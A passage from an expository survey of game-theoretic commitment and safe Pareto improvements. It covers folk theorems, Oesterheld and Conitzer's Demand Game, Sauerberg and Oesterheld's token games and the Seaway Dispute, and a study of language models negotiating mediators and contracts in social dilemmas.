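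An agreement to divide the territory according to each side's chance of winning would avoid the war. A strong country 2 would get 0.7 of the territory and a weak one 0.3. But if country 1 had to rely on country 2's own report of its strength, a weak country 2 would claim to be strong. Inspectors would find out whether country 2 is strong, but they would also discover a weak point in its defences, which country 1 could then attack. A strong country 2 may therefore prefer war to inspection.

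A conditional promise to disclose solves this. Country 2 lets the inspectors in only if country 1 has committed to the agreed division and to leaving the weak point alone. If country 2 turns out to be strong, the countries get 0.3 and 0.7 instead of the 0.2 and 0.6 they would expect from war.

DiGiovanni and Clifton use such promises to prove a folk theorem that does not require incentive compatibility. It covers every feasible profile that gives each player at least the payoff the others could hold her to, given her private information. Players who keep to the agreement share their information with each other but not with anyone who has left it, since she might use that information to escape punishment. The theorem assumes that disclosures are verifiable. If country 2 could show the inspectors a fake army, incentive compatibility would be required again.

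### Getting everyone to sign

The folk theorems show which agreements could hold, including poor ones. Xiong looks for a way of negotiating that leads only to efficient agreements. The players negotiate for up to K rounds. In each round they take turns announcing what they would commit to, then take turns voting. The commitments take effect if everyone votes for them. Otherwise the players move to the next round, and if the last round fails, they play without any commitments.

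Adding a round never lowers a player's equilibrium payoff, because she can veto the first proposal and get what she would have had with one fewer round. Xiong proves that an extra round raises payoffs as long as the outcome is still inefficient. Payoffs in a finite game can't rise forever, so with enough rounds the players reach an efficient outcome. This holds for every equilibrium without empty threats, provided no player is indifferent between two outcomes unless everyone is.

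However, Xiong's definition of efficiency compares only single outcomes. By that standard, mutual fighting is already efficient in fight-or-relinquish, because every other outcome is worse for at least one player. To get payoffs above (2,2), the players would have to be able to propose the coin toss itself.

Tewolde and colleagues tested whether language models would propose and accept binding arrangements. Six models released in 2024 and 2025, each instructed to maximise its own points, played four social dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game. In one condition, every model in a game proposed a mediator, the models voted on the proposals, and each then decided whether to delegate to the winner. In another, they did the same with contracts, which specified payments between the players depending on their actions. On a scale from 0 if everyone defects to 1 if everyone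 cooperates, average payoffs were:

| Arrangement | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| None | 0.07 |
| Mediator | 0.70 |
| Contract | 0.80 |

In the prisoner's dilemma and a trust game, 80% to 89% of the proposed mediators made it an equilibrium for everyone to delegate. The rates were about 22% lower in the other two games. The oldest model, GPT-4o, often failed to delegate to the winning mediator and averaged only 0.24 in that condition. In some cases it wrote that one action was best whatever the others did, but randomised anyway to remain unpredictable.

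Tewolde and colleagues also simulated a population in which the models that earned more became more common. The average payoff rose to about 1 with either mediators or contracts, so agents that refused good agreements or exploited others did not do well. But in each of the four games, full cooperation is a single outcome that every player prefers to mutual defection. The models therefore never had to accept a lottery like the one in fight-or-relinquish, which is certain to leave one player with less than she would have got by refusing.

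## Replacing outcomes one by one when nobody can say how the game would be played

By the commitment folk theorem, two players could hold each other to almost any lottery. But each will sign only if she prefers the lottery to the default, which is how they would play without an agreement. In fight-or-relinquish, the default is certain to be (2,2), so both players can see that the coin toss is better. In Chicken, each driver may expect the default to be better for her than the coin toss. For example, in the version where each driver loses 9 in a collision, each may expect to dare while the other swerves, which is worth 5 to her, while the coin toss is worth only 3. No outcome totals more than 6, so no lottery gives both drivers 5, and at least one driver will reject any lottery even if they are heading for a collision.

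Players who are less sure of themselves can also fail to agree. Sauerberg and Oesterheld point out that they may have no idea which equilibrium would come about, so they can't tell whether a given lottery improves on it. Players may also hide what they believe. A driver who privately fears a collision does better in the negotiations by insisting that she would have dared and won.

Players can make a safe Pareto improvement without knowing what the default is. They replace the bad outcomes that the default might produce with ones that are better for everybody and leave the others unchanged, so nobody ends up with less, whichever outcome the default would have produced.

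### The Demand Game

Oesterheld and Conitzer introduced the idea with a story about two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, which both want a desert where geologists have found oil. Each country decides whether to demand the desert or refrain, and whether to raise an army or send only its leader. Oesterheld and Conitzer give these payoffs, with Aliceland choosing the row:

| | Demand, armed | Refrain, armed | Demand, unarmed | Refrain, unarmed |
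|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Demand, armed** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Refrain, armed** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Demand, unarmed** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **Refrain, unarmed** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

An armed country can invade an unarmed one, so both armed actions strictly dominate both unarmed ones. That leaves the four outcomes in the top left corner, which form a game of Chicken in which war gives each country −3. In one equilibrium Aliceland demands and Bobbesia refrains, and in another they swap roles. In a third, mixed equilibrium, each country demands with probability 1/4, which leads to war one time in sixteen and gives each country 0.75 on average.

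The parliaments leave the decision to two commissions, led by Alice and Bob, whose judgment they trust more than their own. By default, each parliament tells its commission to do whatever is best for its country. The parliaments could instead agree on (1,1) for certain, but this might leave one country worse off. For example, if Alice would have demanded the desert and Bob would have backed down, Aliceland gets 1 instead of 2.

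Oesterheld and Conitzer's solution is to give both commissions a different instruction. They may choose only unarmed actions, and they must treat a clash of unarmed demands as if it were as bad as war. Alice and Bob then play by these numbers:

| | Bob demands, unarmed | Bob refrains, unarmed |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice demands, unarmed** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| **Alice refrains, unarmed** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

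These are the same numbers as in the armed game, so Alice and Bob should choose as they would have there. If they would have gone to war, they now both make unarmed demands, which is really worth 1 to each country. Otherwise, they reach the unarmed counterpart of the outcome they would have reached, with the same payoffs as before. Under the mixed equilibrium, each country's average payoff rises from 0.75 to 1.

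The false −3 is essential. If Alice and Bob used the countries' real payoffs, an unarmed demand would give 1 if the other side demanded and 2 if it refrained, while refraining would give 0 and 1 respectively. Demanding would then be strictly dominant, so the result would always be (1,1), and a country that would have won the desert by default would be worse off under the agreement.

Neither parliament should give the new instruction unconditionally, because the other could then send an army against an unarmed neighbour. Each should make it conditional on the other giving the same instruction. If the other doesn't, its commission demands with an army, which limits the other country to a payoff of at most 0. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that players can support any safe Pareto improvement this way, as long as the default gives each player at least the payoff the others could limit her to.

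### What "safe" means

Let Γ be the original game and Γˢ the modified one. Write Π(Γ) for the outcome that the representatives would reach in Γ, which nobody has to be able to predict. Γˢ is a safe Pareto improvement (SPI) on Γ if

u(Π(Γˢ)) ≥ u(Π(Γ))

for every player with certainty. It is a strict SPI if, in addition, some player gains with positive probability. The u on both sides is the original players' own utility, whatever numbers they have told their representatives to pursue.

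To establish this inequality without predicting either side, Oesterheld and Conitzer make two assumptions about how the representatives' play in one game relates to their play in another.

The first is that representatives never play strictly dominated actions, and that deleting such an action does not change how they play the remaining game. Repeatedly deleting dominated actions produces the reduced game, which here consists of the four armed outcomes.

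The second is that representatives play isomorphic reduced games isomorphically. Two games are isomorphic if one can match each player's actions in the first with her actions in the second so that, for every outcome a,

u_i(a) = λ_i · u′_i(Φ(a)) + c_i.

Here Φ(a) is the matching outcome, λ_i is a positive number and c_i is any constant. The unit and zero of a utility scale are arbitrary, so the two games differ only in the names of their actions. In the Demand Game, armed actions match unarmed ones, with every λ_i equal to 1 and every c_i equal to 0.

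Sometimes the first assumption is enough. It fixes the default of a prisoner's dilemma at mutual defection, so telling both representatives to cooperate is an SPI. There are even games in which only one player has to bind herself, such as Oesterheld and Conitzer's Temptation Game:

| | C | F |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | 1, 2 | 5, 1 |
| **R** | 0, 0 | 4, 4 |

T strictly dominates R, and once R is eliminated, player 2 prefers C, so the default payoffs are (1,2). If player 1 commits her representative to playing R, player 2's best response is F, and both players get 4.

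In *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) compare an SPI to a dominant choice under uncertainty. Each way the agents might play all the games is treated as a possible state of the world. An SPI is at least as good for every player in every state that fits the assumptions, so a player can prefer it without assigning probabilities to the states. This appeals to Oesterheld and Conitzer because they think the problem of predicting which equilibrium people will select is probably unsolvable. The argument also works for an outsider, such as a friend of Alice and Bob who has to choose which of two games they will play.

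### Can the two assumptions be trusted?

Removing strictly dominated actions, which game theorists rarely question, makes sense only if the representatives play the game once and can't make commitments of their own. Two representatives who could sign a pact in a prisoner's dilemma might well cooperate, even though cooperation is strictly dominated.

Trying to find more SPIs by also removing weakly dominated actions leads to contradictions. An action is weakly dominated if some alternative is never worse and sometimes better. In some games, removing such actions in one order leaves a single outcome, and removing them in another order leaves a different one, so the representatives would have to play both with certainty.

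The assumption about isomorphic games seems easier to doubt, because people respond to more than payoffs. Thomas Schelling observed that they often coordinate on a "focal point", an option that stands out for reasons not in the payoff table. Alice might think it shameful to threaten a neighbour with an army but normal to send a politician with a claim. She would then demand more often in the unarmed game, even if Aliceland paid her by the same table in both. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that any context that matters belongs in the description of the game, so the armed and unarmed games would no longer count as isomorphic. This preserves the assumption, but the players then have to check that the new game feels like the old one to the people playing it, as well as that the payoffs match.

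Rock-paper-scissors is a symmetric game, so it is isomorphic to itself when one renames rock as paper, paper as scissors and scissors as rock. If play had to follow every isomorphism, a representative who plays rock would have to play paper in the same game. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore assume only that play follows at least one isomorphism. It doesn't matter to the players which one, because if one isomorphism between two games is Pareto-improving, all of them are.

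To show that the assumptions are consistent, Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine that each representative owns a book with a page for every reduced game, where isomorphic games share a page and each page recommends an action. A representative deletes the dominated actions, looks up the page, translates the recommendation back into the game at hand and follows it. Alice's book and Bob's may have different authors and may recommend actions that lead to war, but the representatives still satisfy both assumptions. The assumptions therefore require little competence, since the representatives need only make the same mistakes in games that differ just in name.

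### Inventing new outcomes

Aliceland and Bobbesia are lucky that their game has unarmed actions that mirror the armed ones. In fight-or-relinquish, the players want to improve their outcome with a coin toss, but that is not one of their actions.

Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore also consider players who can make up new actions. In their perfect-coordination token game, each representative picks a symbol that means nothing in itself, and the players have agreed in advance what they will do for each combination of symbols. They specify two sets of numbers:

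- The utilities uˢ are the ones the representatives pursue when they choose their symbols.
- The values uᵉ are the expected payoffs that the original players get once they translate the symbols into play.

The players may choose any values for uˢ, because these numbers are only instructions. Each uᵉ, however, must lie in the feasible set u(Δ(A)), because the players must be able to deliver it through some lottery over the outcomes of the original game. Committing to correlated strategies lets the players bind themselves to such lotteries, and the better the lotteries available to them, the better the replacements they can offer for a bad outcome.

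Suppose, for example, that Aliceland and Bobbesia had only their armed actions. They could give each commission two symbols, D and R, and agree on this translation:

| Alice's and Bob's symbols | Utilities they pursue (uˢ) | What the countries then do | Real payoffs (uᵉ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| D, D | −3, −3 | Both refrain | 1, 1 |
| D, R | 2, 0 | Aliceland demands, Bobbesia refrains | 2, 0 |
| R, D | 0, 2 | Aliceland refrains, Bobbesia demands | 0, 2 |
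| R, R | 1, 1 | Both refrain | 1, 1 |

Only the first row differs from the default. The countries could also have replaced war with a lottery that favours one of them, and choosing between such replacements is itself a bargaining problem.

The lottery that replaces an outcome need not be a correlated equilibrium. In the first row, a country that knows the other will refrain would get 2 instead of 1 by demanding the desert. The countries refrain because they have committed to it. They could have avoided this particular commitment by tossing a coin between (2,0) and (0,2), which is also worth 1 to each and gives neither a reason to disobey. Fight-or-relinquish has no such alternative, so the players need commitment to translate their symbols into the coin toss.

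### Testing whether a safe improvement exists

In token games of this kind, the players can find out whether a strict SPI exists by checking, for each outcome that the default might produce, whether any lottery Pareto-improves on it. They can run each check with the second linear program from earlier, which tests a target for waste.

If some lottery improves on at least one possible outcome, the players can replace that outcome with the lottery and leave the others unchanged. If none does, every possible outcome is Pareto-optimal in the feasible set, so any change would hurt some player and no strict SPI exists.

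In the Chicken game with the −9 collision, the payoffs in each of the other three outcomes total 6, the highest total in the game, so nothing improves on those outcomes. A lottery can improve on the collision, so a strict SPI exists as long as the drivers might collide. In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is always the other's loss, every outcome is Pareto-optimal, so no strict SPI exists.

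The test requires a list of the outcomes that might occur, but not their probabilities. Players who can't rule anything out can list every outcome of the reduced game. They may then replace an outcome that would never have happened, but this does no harm.

The players need to solve at most one linear program per outcome, so the test takes polynomial time. Finding an SPI that uses only existing actions, like the unarmed one in the Demand Game, is much harder. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that deciding whether such an SPI exists is NP-complete, even with two players.

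A token game lets the players deal with each outcome separately, while replacing an action changes a whole row or column at once. When Aliceland swaps its armed demand for an unarmed one, the outcome changes both when Bobbesia demands and when Bobbesia refrains. Players who replace actions therefore have to find replacements for all of the actions, and those replacements have to fit together. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that finding them is at least as hard as looking for a copy of one network inside a larger one, which is an NP-complete problem.

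The Demand Game is small enough to search by hand. Each country has two surviving actions and can match them to its four original actions in 12 ways, so there are 144 combinations for the pair. If each country had 40 actions, of which 20 survived, there would be about 10⁵⁹ combinations, but 400 linear programs would be enough for a token game of that size.

The NP-completeness proof covers only SPIs that one can derive with certain rules of inference, such as chaining a comparison between games A and B with one between B and C. In their 2025 paper, Oesterheld and Conitzer show that these rules can derive every SPI that follows from the two assumptions, so the result holds for all such SPIs. They also show that players given an explicit list of games can find all the SPIs among them in polynomial time, and that the search becomes hard because players can modify a game in so many ways.

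### How much the players can gain safely

Oesterheld and Conitzer's Lemma 13 shows that inventing new symbols and utilities for a token game does no better than copying the original game. For any SPI that uses a perfect-coordination token game, there is another with the same expected payoffs in which the representatives play an exact copy of the original game, with the original utilities, and the players change only what the results are worth.

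To see why, take any SPI of this kind. For each outcome a of the original game, let the value of a's copy be what the players would get from the SPI on average in the cases where the default would have been a. This average is at least as good as a for everyone, because the SPI never leaves anybody worse off. It is also feasible, because the feasible set is convex and so contains any average of feasible profiles. This last step would fail for players who could only randomise independently.

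The construction uses probabilities that the players may not have, so they can't always convert a given SPI into a copy with the same expected payoffs. But the lemma makes it much easier to work out what is possible, because a designer only has to choose a replacement for each outcome that is no worse for any player.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) applies the same idea to programs that read each other's code. In its method, called renegotiation, the programs work out which outcome their default versions would have produced and, if it is inefficient, replace it with a Pareto improvement.

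#### Moving points on a graph

Oesterheld and Conitzer's Theorem 15 identifies improvements that two players can be sure of reaching safely. The feasible set can be plotted with player 1's payoff on the horizontal axis and player 2's on the vertical axis, a cross at each possible default outcome, and a dot at the default's expected payoffs. Players who knew where the dot was could agree on any feasible point above it and to its right. Players who want a safe improvement have to move the crosses instead, without moving any cross down or to the left.

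The players can move every cross straight up, which gives player 2 the whole gain. To decide how far, they draw a straight line from the highest feasible point above the leftmost cross to the highest feasible point above the rightmost cross. The line lies inside the feasible set because the set is convex. If they move every cross up to the line, the dot also moves straight up to it, whatever the probabilities are. A cross that is already above the line can stay where it is, which can only raise the dot. Moving the crosses to the right instead gives a second line, on which player 1 receives the whole gain.

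The other improvements the players can reach depend on whether some feasible profile is at least as good for both players as every cross. If there is one, they can move all the crosses to it, which amounts to agreeing on a single lottery and doesn't require a token game. They can then safely reach any improvement on or below either line, or on or below the part of the set's upper right edge that is at least as good for both players as every cross. If there is no such profile, the theorem guarantees only the improvements on or below both lines.

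Requiring an improvement to be safe can reduce the players' gains where the edge of the feasible set bends. Suppose the edge runs from (0,10) through (4,8) to (6,4), and the default is equally likely to be (0,2) or (5,2), for an average of (2.5,2). Players who knew these probabilities could agree on (2.5,8.75), which lies on the edge. A safe improvement that keeps player 1's average at 2.5 must give her 0 in the first case and 5 in the second. The most player 2 can get in those cases is 10 and 6, which average 8 rather than 8.75.

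#### The price of safety

The cost can be much larger than that. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that sometimes an outcome is better for both players than the default's expected payoffs, and yet no SPI of this kind can match it. With names added for the actions, Oesterheld and Conitzer's example is this game:

| | Grab | Yield | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Grab** | −5, −5 | 4, 0 | 10, −100 |
| **Yield** | 0, 4 | 1, 1 | 10, −100 |
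| **Share** | −100, 10 | −100, 10 | 3, 3 |

Grab and Yield both strictly dominate Share, so the representatives will never reach (3,3) on their own. They will play the Chicken game that remains.

Suppose the default is (4,0) or (0,4), each with probability 1/2. Each player then expects 2, so both would gain in expectation by agreeing on (3,3). But (4,0) and (0,4) are both Pareto-optimal in the feasible set, and an SPI must leave them unchanged because whoever would have received 4 must not receive less. No strict SPI exists, so each player still expects only 2.

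If the representatives sometimes reach (1,1) or (−5,−5), the players can safely replace those outcomes with (3,3). Say that (4,0) and (0,4) have probability 0.3 each. The remaining 0.4 then contributes 3 instead of something worse, and each player expects

0.3 × 4 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.4 × 3 = 2.4.

In general, if each one-sided outcome has probability p, the safe result gives each player 3 − 2p, which is 2p less than they would get by agreeing on (3,3).

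| Default | Expected payoff by default | With every bad outcome replaced by (3,3) | Agreeing on (3,3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4,0) or (0,4), 1/2 each | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| (4,0) or (0,4), 0.3 each, otherwise (1,1) | 1.6 | 2.4 | 3 |
| Mixed equilibrium | 0.63 | 2.53 | 3 |
| Always (1,1) | 1 | 3 | 3 |

The second row also shows that Theorem 15 is conservative. Both of its lines run from (0,4) to (4,0), so it guarantees equal payoffs only up to (2,2), although the players can safely get 2.4 each. The theorem uses only the range of payoffs that each player might get by default, and its straight lines cut off the corner of the feasible set at (3,3).

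The Demand Game has no such loss in total payoff. Each of its three peaceful armed outcomes already has a total payoff of 2, the highest any lottery can reach, and so does the replacement for war.

Whether the players should insist on safety depends on what they believe. If both think that (4,0) and (0,4) are equally likely, they should agree on (3,3), and insisting on safety would lower each player's expected payoff by 1. But if each is confident of being the one who gets 4, neither will accept 3. They can still agree on a safe improvement that removes (−5,−5) and (1,1), because whoever turns out to be right still gets 4.

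### What the token game needs

A token game adds a round of coordination. The representatives have to choose their symbols, see each other's choices, and then carry out the lottery that the symbols stand for. Two armies already marching into the desert may not have time for this.

The extra round must also leave the payoffs of the original outcomes unchanged. This condition might fail in Chicken, where a winner can lose her friends' admiration if the result is arranged beforehand. In the version with the −9 collision, a driver who wins without the agreement gets 5. If winning through symbols is worth only 4 to her, the agreement leaves her worse off, so it is not safe.

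The representatives must also really pursue the utilities they have been given. Suppose Alice secretly goes by Aliceland's real payoffs, while Bob follows his instructions. Alice knows that a clash of demands is harmless, so she always demands. Bob treats a clash as worth −3, so if he expects her to demand, he backs down, and Aliceland gets the desert every time. To prevent this, each side must be able to check how the other's representative makes decisions. Sauerberg and Oesterheld think this is sometimes possible, but not when the decisions take place in the minds of people with a stake in the result.

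## Safe improvements the players carry out themselves

If Aliceland can't check Bob's real goals, it can't rely on him to treat a harmless clash as a war. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld avoid this problem by letting the players choose the symbols themselves and pursue their real interests. But without false utilities, a clash of symbols deters the players only if it leaves them worse off.

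The players first sign an agreement that assigns a lottery over the original game's outcomes to each combination of symbols. Each player then writes a symbol on a piece of paper, and they turn the papers over at the same time. Players who are far apart can use sealed messages instead. A public draw selects an outcome from the assigned lottery, and the players have to play it. Anyone who sees the symbols and the draw can check whether they did. If t is a combination of symbols and Ψ(t) is its lottery, the payoffs of the token game are u(t) = u(Ψ(t)), so they must all lie in the feasible set.

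### The Seaway Dispute

Melting sea ice has opened a shipping route between two countries. Part of it lies within each country's territory, but most of it was unclaimed. Each country claims either the full seaway (F) or only the disputed part (P), and backs its claim with its navy (N) or with an announcement (A). PN, for example, is a naval claim to the disputed part. When both countries claim the same area, the payoffs are:

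| | Both claim the disputed part | Both claim the full seaway |
|---|---|---|
| **Both announce** | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| **Only country 1 sends its navy** | 5, 0 | 8, −1 |
| **Only country 2 sends its navy** | 0, 5 | −1, 8 |
| **Both send their navies** | −10, −10 | −50, −50 |

If one country claims the full seaway and the other claims only the disputed part, international outrage gives the first a payoff of −10 and the second 10. Claiming the disputed part by announcement (PA) therefore strictly dominates claiming the full seaway by announcement (FA) or by navy (FN). The four remaining outcomes, in which both countries claim only the disputed part, form a game of Chicken. If one country sends a navy and the other makes an announcement, the first gets 5 and the second 0. If both make announcements, they share control and get 2 each. If both send navies, they fight a war and get −10 each.

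If each country expects to win with its navy, neither will accept less than 5, and no lottery gives both of them that much. They can still agree on this token game:

| Symbols | Default payoffs | Token payoffs | Lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| PA, PA | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 | 0.4 (FN, FA), 0.4 (FA, FN), 0.2 (PA, PA) |
| PN, PA | 5, 0 | 5, 2 | 2/3 (FN, FA), 1/3 (FA, FN) |
| PA, PN | 0, 5 | 2, 5 | 1/3 (FN, FA), 2/3 (FA, FN) |
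| PN, PN | −10, −10 | −4, −4 | 1/2 (PA, PA), 1/2 (PN, PN) |

Every token payoff is 0.6 times the default payoff plus 2, so the token game is isomorphic to the four outcomes that remain. If the other country makes an announcement, a country gains 3 by choosing the navy in the original game and 1.8 in the token game. If the other country chooses the navy, a country loses 10 by doing the same in the original game and 6 in the token game. The gain and the loss shrink by the same factor, so a country that would have sent its navy should also choose the naval symbol. In the mixed equilibrium, for example, each country chooses the navy with probability 3/13 in both games, but its expected payoff rises from 1.54 to 2.92.

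In the last row, both countries choose the naval symbol and have to go to war half the time, although they could share the disputed part peacefully. They can't simply remove the war from the agreement because, as in the Demand Game, neither country would then have a reason to back down.

For the same reason, the agreement has to hold even when both countries want to cancel it. After a clash, both would prefer a fair coin toss between (8,−1) and (−1,8), worth 3.5 each, to the −4 they agreed to. If they expected to renegotiate in this way, the naval symbol would strictly dominate the other, and they would always end up with 3.5 each. A country that would have won 5 by default would then be worse off for signing. An ordinary contract may therefore not be binding enough, because the parties can dissolve it by mutual consent.

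### One straight line for each player

To find a safe token game, the players need a map from the payoffs of the reduced game to new ones. Because the token game has to be isomorphic to the reduced game, the map has to be a rising straight line for each player i,

v_i → m_i · v_i + b_i, with m_i > 0.

It also has to satisfy two constraints:

- No payoff falls, and at least one rises.
- Every outcome of the reduced game lands on a profile in the feasible set.

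Designers who replace outcomes one by one face the same two constraints, but they can choose each replacement separately. Here, a player's line must assign the same new payoff to outcomes that had the same old payoff. If two outcomes are both worth 2 to player 1, their new payoffs to her must also be equal, even if only one of the outcomes leaves room for improvement.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that the two assumptions support only one other type of safe token game. In that type, every token outcome is at least as good for everyone as every outcome of the reduced game, so the players might as well agree on a single lottery. In the Seaway Dispute, that lottery would have to give each country at least 5. For any token game that fits neither type, Sauerberg and Oesterheld construct a way of playing all games that satisfies both assumptions but doesn't make the token game an improvement.

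A line's slope and intercept can both vary, so the players may have several maps to choose from. The two countries could instead add 1 to every payoff, which gives the feasible payoffs (6,1), (1,6), (3,3) and (−9,−9). A country that is sure of winning prefers this map because it would get 6 instead of 5, while a country that fears a war prefers the other map, which gives it −4 instead of −9.

### Outcomes that cannot move

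Suppose that one outcome of the reduced game is Pareto-optimal in the feasible set. Any change to its payoffs would make some player worse off, so the map must leave those payoffs unchanged. Each player's line then has a fixed point, a payoff that it maps to itself.

If the fixed payoff is a player's highest, a line with a slope below 1 can raise her other payoffs towards it. For example, 0.6v + 2 keeps 5 fixed and moves every other payoff 40% of the way there. If the fixed payoff is her lowest, a line with a slope above 1 can raise the others further above it. If she has payoffs on both sides of it, a slope below 1 would reduce the higher ones and a slope above 1 would reduce the lower ones, so her line can only be v → v, which changes nothing.

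If a game has two Pareto-optimal profiles with different payoffs, the map must leave every payoff unchanged. Both players' payoffs must differ between the two profiles, because if one player got the same in both, the profile that gave the other player more would be a Pareto improvement. Each player's line therefore has two fixed points, and the only line through both is v → v.

In their Theorem 4.3, Sauerberg and Oesterheld use these facts to work out exactly when a two-player game has a safe token improvement. They assume that the reduced game has at least two different payoff profiles. (If it has only one, as in fight-or-relinquish, the players just need a better lottery.)

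| Pareto-optimal profiles in the reduced game | Safe token improvement? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Always | The Seaway Dispute |
| One, at each player's highest or lowest payoff | Always | Both players have the same favourite outcome |
| One, at the highest or lowest payoff of only one player | Only if she can gain alone wherever her payoff differs from the fixed one | Seaway, if a naval victory is worth 7 to country 1 |
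| One, between other payoffs for both players | Never | Seaway, if joint control of the disputed part is worth 3.5 to each |
| Two or more | Never | Seaway, if a naval victory is worth 7 to either country |

When no outcome is Pareto-optimal, the players can move every profile a small step towards the point where both would have their highest feasible payoff, here (10,10). A small enough step is feasible, even though the point itself usually isn't. Let p be a feasible improvement on a profile v. If p lies to one side of the line from v to (10,10), one player's favourite feasible profile lies on the other side. The segment between p and that profile crosses the line at a point that is feasible because the feasible set is convex.

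In the third row, country 1's victory gives payoffs of (7,0), which no lottery can improve. Country 2 has payoffs both above and below 0, so its line can't change. Country 1's line can change, and 5v/7 + 2 moves its payoffs as far towards 7 as is feasible, where v is the original payoff. This raises country 1's payoff from 0 to 2 when it backs down and from −10 to about −5.1 in a war, while country 2 gains nothing. This kind of improvement is impossible if, at some outcome, every feasible way to give one player more also gives more to the player whose line can't change.

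The fourth row shows that a better compromise can make a safe improvement impossible. If joint control is worth 3.5 to each country, it is Pareto-optimal, and its payoff lies between those of war (−10) and victory (5). Neither line can then change, although both countries would still like to avoid the war.

#### The Demand Game

The same problem arises between Aliceland and Bobbesia. Their three peaceful armed outcomes, (2,0), (1,1) and (0,2), are all Pareto-optimal, so each country's line has to leave 0, 1 and 2 where they are, and therefore −3 too. No token game that the countries play themselves can safely raise the payoff of war. Oesterheld and Conitzer could replace the war with an outcome worth 1 to each country only because the representatives continued to treat it as −3.

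#### Where the room for improvement comes from

In the Seaway Dispute, the better lotteries all use claims to the full seaway, which neither country would make by default. This reflects a general fact about two-player games. If no action is strictly dominated, the reduced game is the whole game, so it includes each player's favourite outcome. With ties broken in the other player's favour, both of these outcomes are Pareto-optimal. If their payoffs differ, they fix the map. If their payoffs are the same, the players can agree on either one and don't need symbols.

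In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld measured how often safe improvements exist. They generated 50,000 two-player games of each size from 3×3 to 9×9, with every payoff drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Token games gave a safe improvement in 9.0% of them. In 7.5%, the players could improve safely just by agreeing on a single lottery, so token games added only about 1.5 percentage points. Giving representatives new utilities over existing actions worked in 6.4%. Real disputes don't have randomly drawn payoffs, but the results suggest that games like the Seaway Dispute are uncommon.

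#### Finding the map

A linear program can find a suitable map, if one exists, for any number of players. It repeats the earlier feasibility test for every profile in the reduced game, replacing the fixed target with m_i · v_i + b_i. The unknowns are the slopes, the constants and a separate set of lottery probabilities for each profile. The Seaway Dispute has four such profiles and sixteen outcomes, so its program has 64 probabilities, two slopes and two constants.

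Linear programs can require a slope to be nonnegative but not strictly positive. A slope of zero would give a player the same payoff whatever happened, so she would have no reason to choose one symbol over another. Sauerberg and Oesterheld fix this by mixing in a small share of the original payoffs, which makes the slope positive and keeps the solution feasible. The result may keep improving as this share shrinks toward zero, so sometimes there is no best safe token game.

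### Single outcomes instead of lotteries

The players can also assign a single outcome, instead of a lottery, to each combination of symbols. They then get exactly the token payoffs, with no draw to arrange or dispute. Sauerberg and Oesterheld call a game of this kind a pure token game, and one that uses lotteries a correlated token game.

Their contract negotiation example, which they use to illustrate a different kind of commitment, also allows a pure token game. Alice, a lawyer, can hide loopholes in the fine print, and Bob can insist on a simple contract, which limits the harm from loopholes but gives both players less flexibility. By default, Alice uses loopholes and Bob insists on simplicity. Each also makes a low, medium or high demand, which nobody can predict. For every combination of demands, both would be exactly 1 better off with a complicated contract and no loopholes. They can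 therefore agree on that kind of contract and announce their demands as symbols. This maps each player's default payoff v to v + 1, so neither can end up worse off.

Pure token games offer far fewer payoffs. In the Seaway Dispute, (5,0) is the only single outcome that gives country 1 at least 5 and country 2 at least 0. Likewise, (0,5) is the only one that gives country 1 at least 0 and country 2 at least 5. Neither outcome can be replaced with another, so the whole map is fixed, and the countries can improve on the default only with lotteries.

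Requiring single outcomes also makes the search harder in games with many players, because a mixture of two acceptable replacements may not be available. For n players, Sauerberg and Oesterheld's method picks at most n + 1 profiles of the reduced game, enough to determine all n lines, and tries every assignment of outcomes to those profiles. With two players and sixteen outcomes, that is at most 16³ = 4,096 assignments. For any fixed number of players, the time needed is polynomial in the size of the table, but the exponent grows with the number of players. With lotteries, the linear program takes polynomial time for any number of players.

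Finding a pure token game becomes NP-complete if the game's description lists only its nonzero payoffs. The proof converts a colouring problem into a search for a safe map. In the colouring problem, each point in a network must get one of three colours so that no two linked points match. Each player represents a point, and the new value of that player's payoff of 1 represents the point's colour and can be 1, 2 or 3.

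### Safe on average, not in every draw

With lotteries, the word "safe" needs a qualification. Whatever symbols the players choose, their expected payoffs are at least as high as those of the matching default outcome. The draw itself can still leave a player with less than she would have had by default, and in the Seaway Dispute it often does:

| Default outcome | Result of the draw | Probability | Change for country 1 | Change for country 2 |
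|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 0 | 8, −1 | 2/3 | +3 | −1 |
| 5, 0 | −1, 8 | 1/3 | −6 | +8 |
| 2, 2 | 8, −1 | 0.4 | +6 | −3 |
| 2, 2 | −1, 8 | 0.4 | −3 | +6 |
| 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| −10, −10 | 2, 2 | 1/2 | +12 | +12 |
| −10, −10 | −10, −10 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |

If country 1 would have won by default, every possible draw leaves one of the countries worse off than it would have been. A government that would have gained the disputed waters without a fight now has a one in three chance of losing both them and some of its own territory. The improvement is still real if the payoffs are true utilities. But the guarantee covers only the uncertainty about how the countries would have played, so they still have to accept the risk of the draw.

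The draw also gives the countries strong reasons to cheat. Suppose it selects (FN, FA), which gives country 1 a payoff of 8 and country 2 a payoff of −1. If country 2 retreats to a partial claim, the outrage falls on country 1, and country 2 gets 10. Preventing this requires a penalty greater than 11. Even country 1, the winner, could raise its payoff from 8 to 10 by retreating. These temptations exist because the lotteries rely on strictly dominated actions, which a country always has a reason to abandon.

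### Acting on a default that players can reveal

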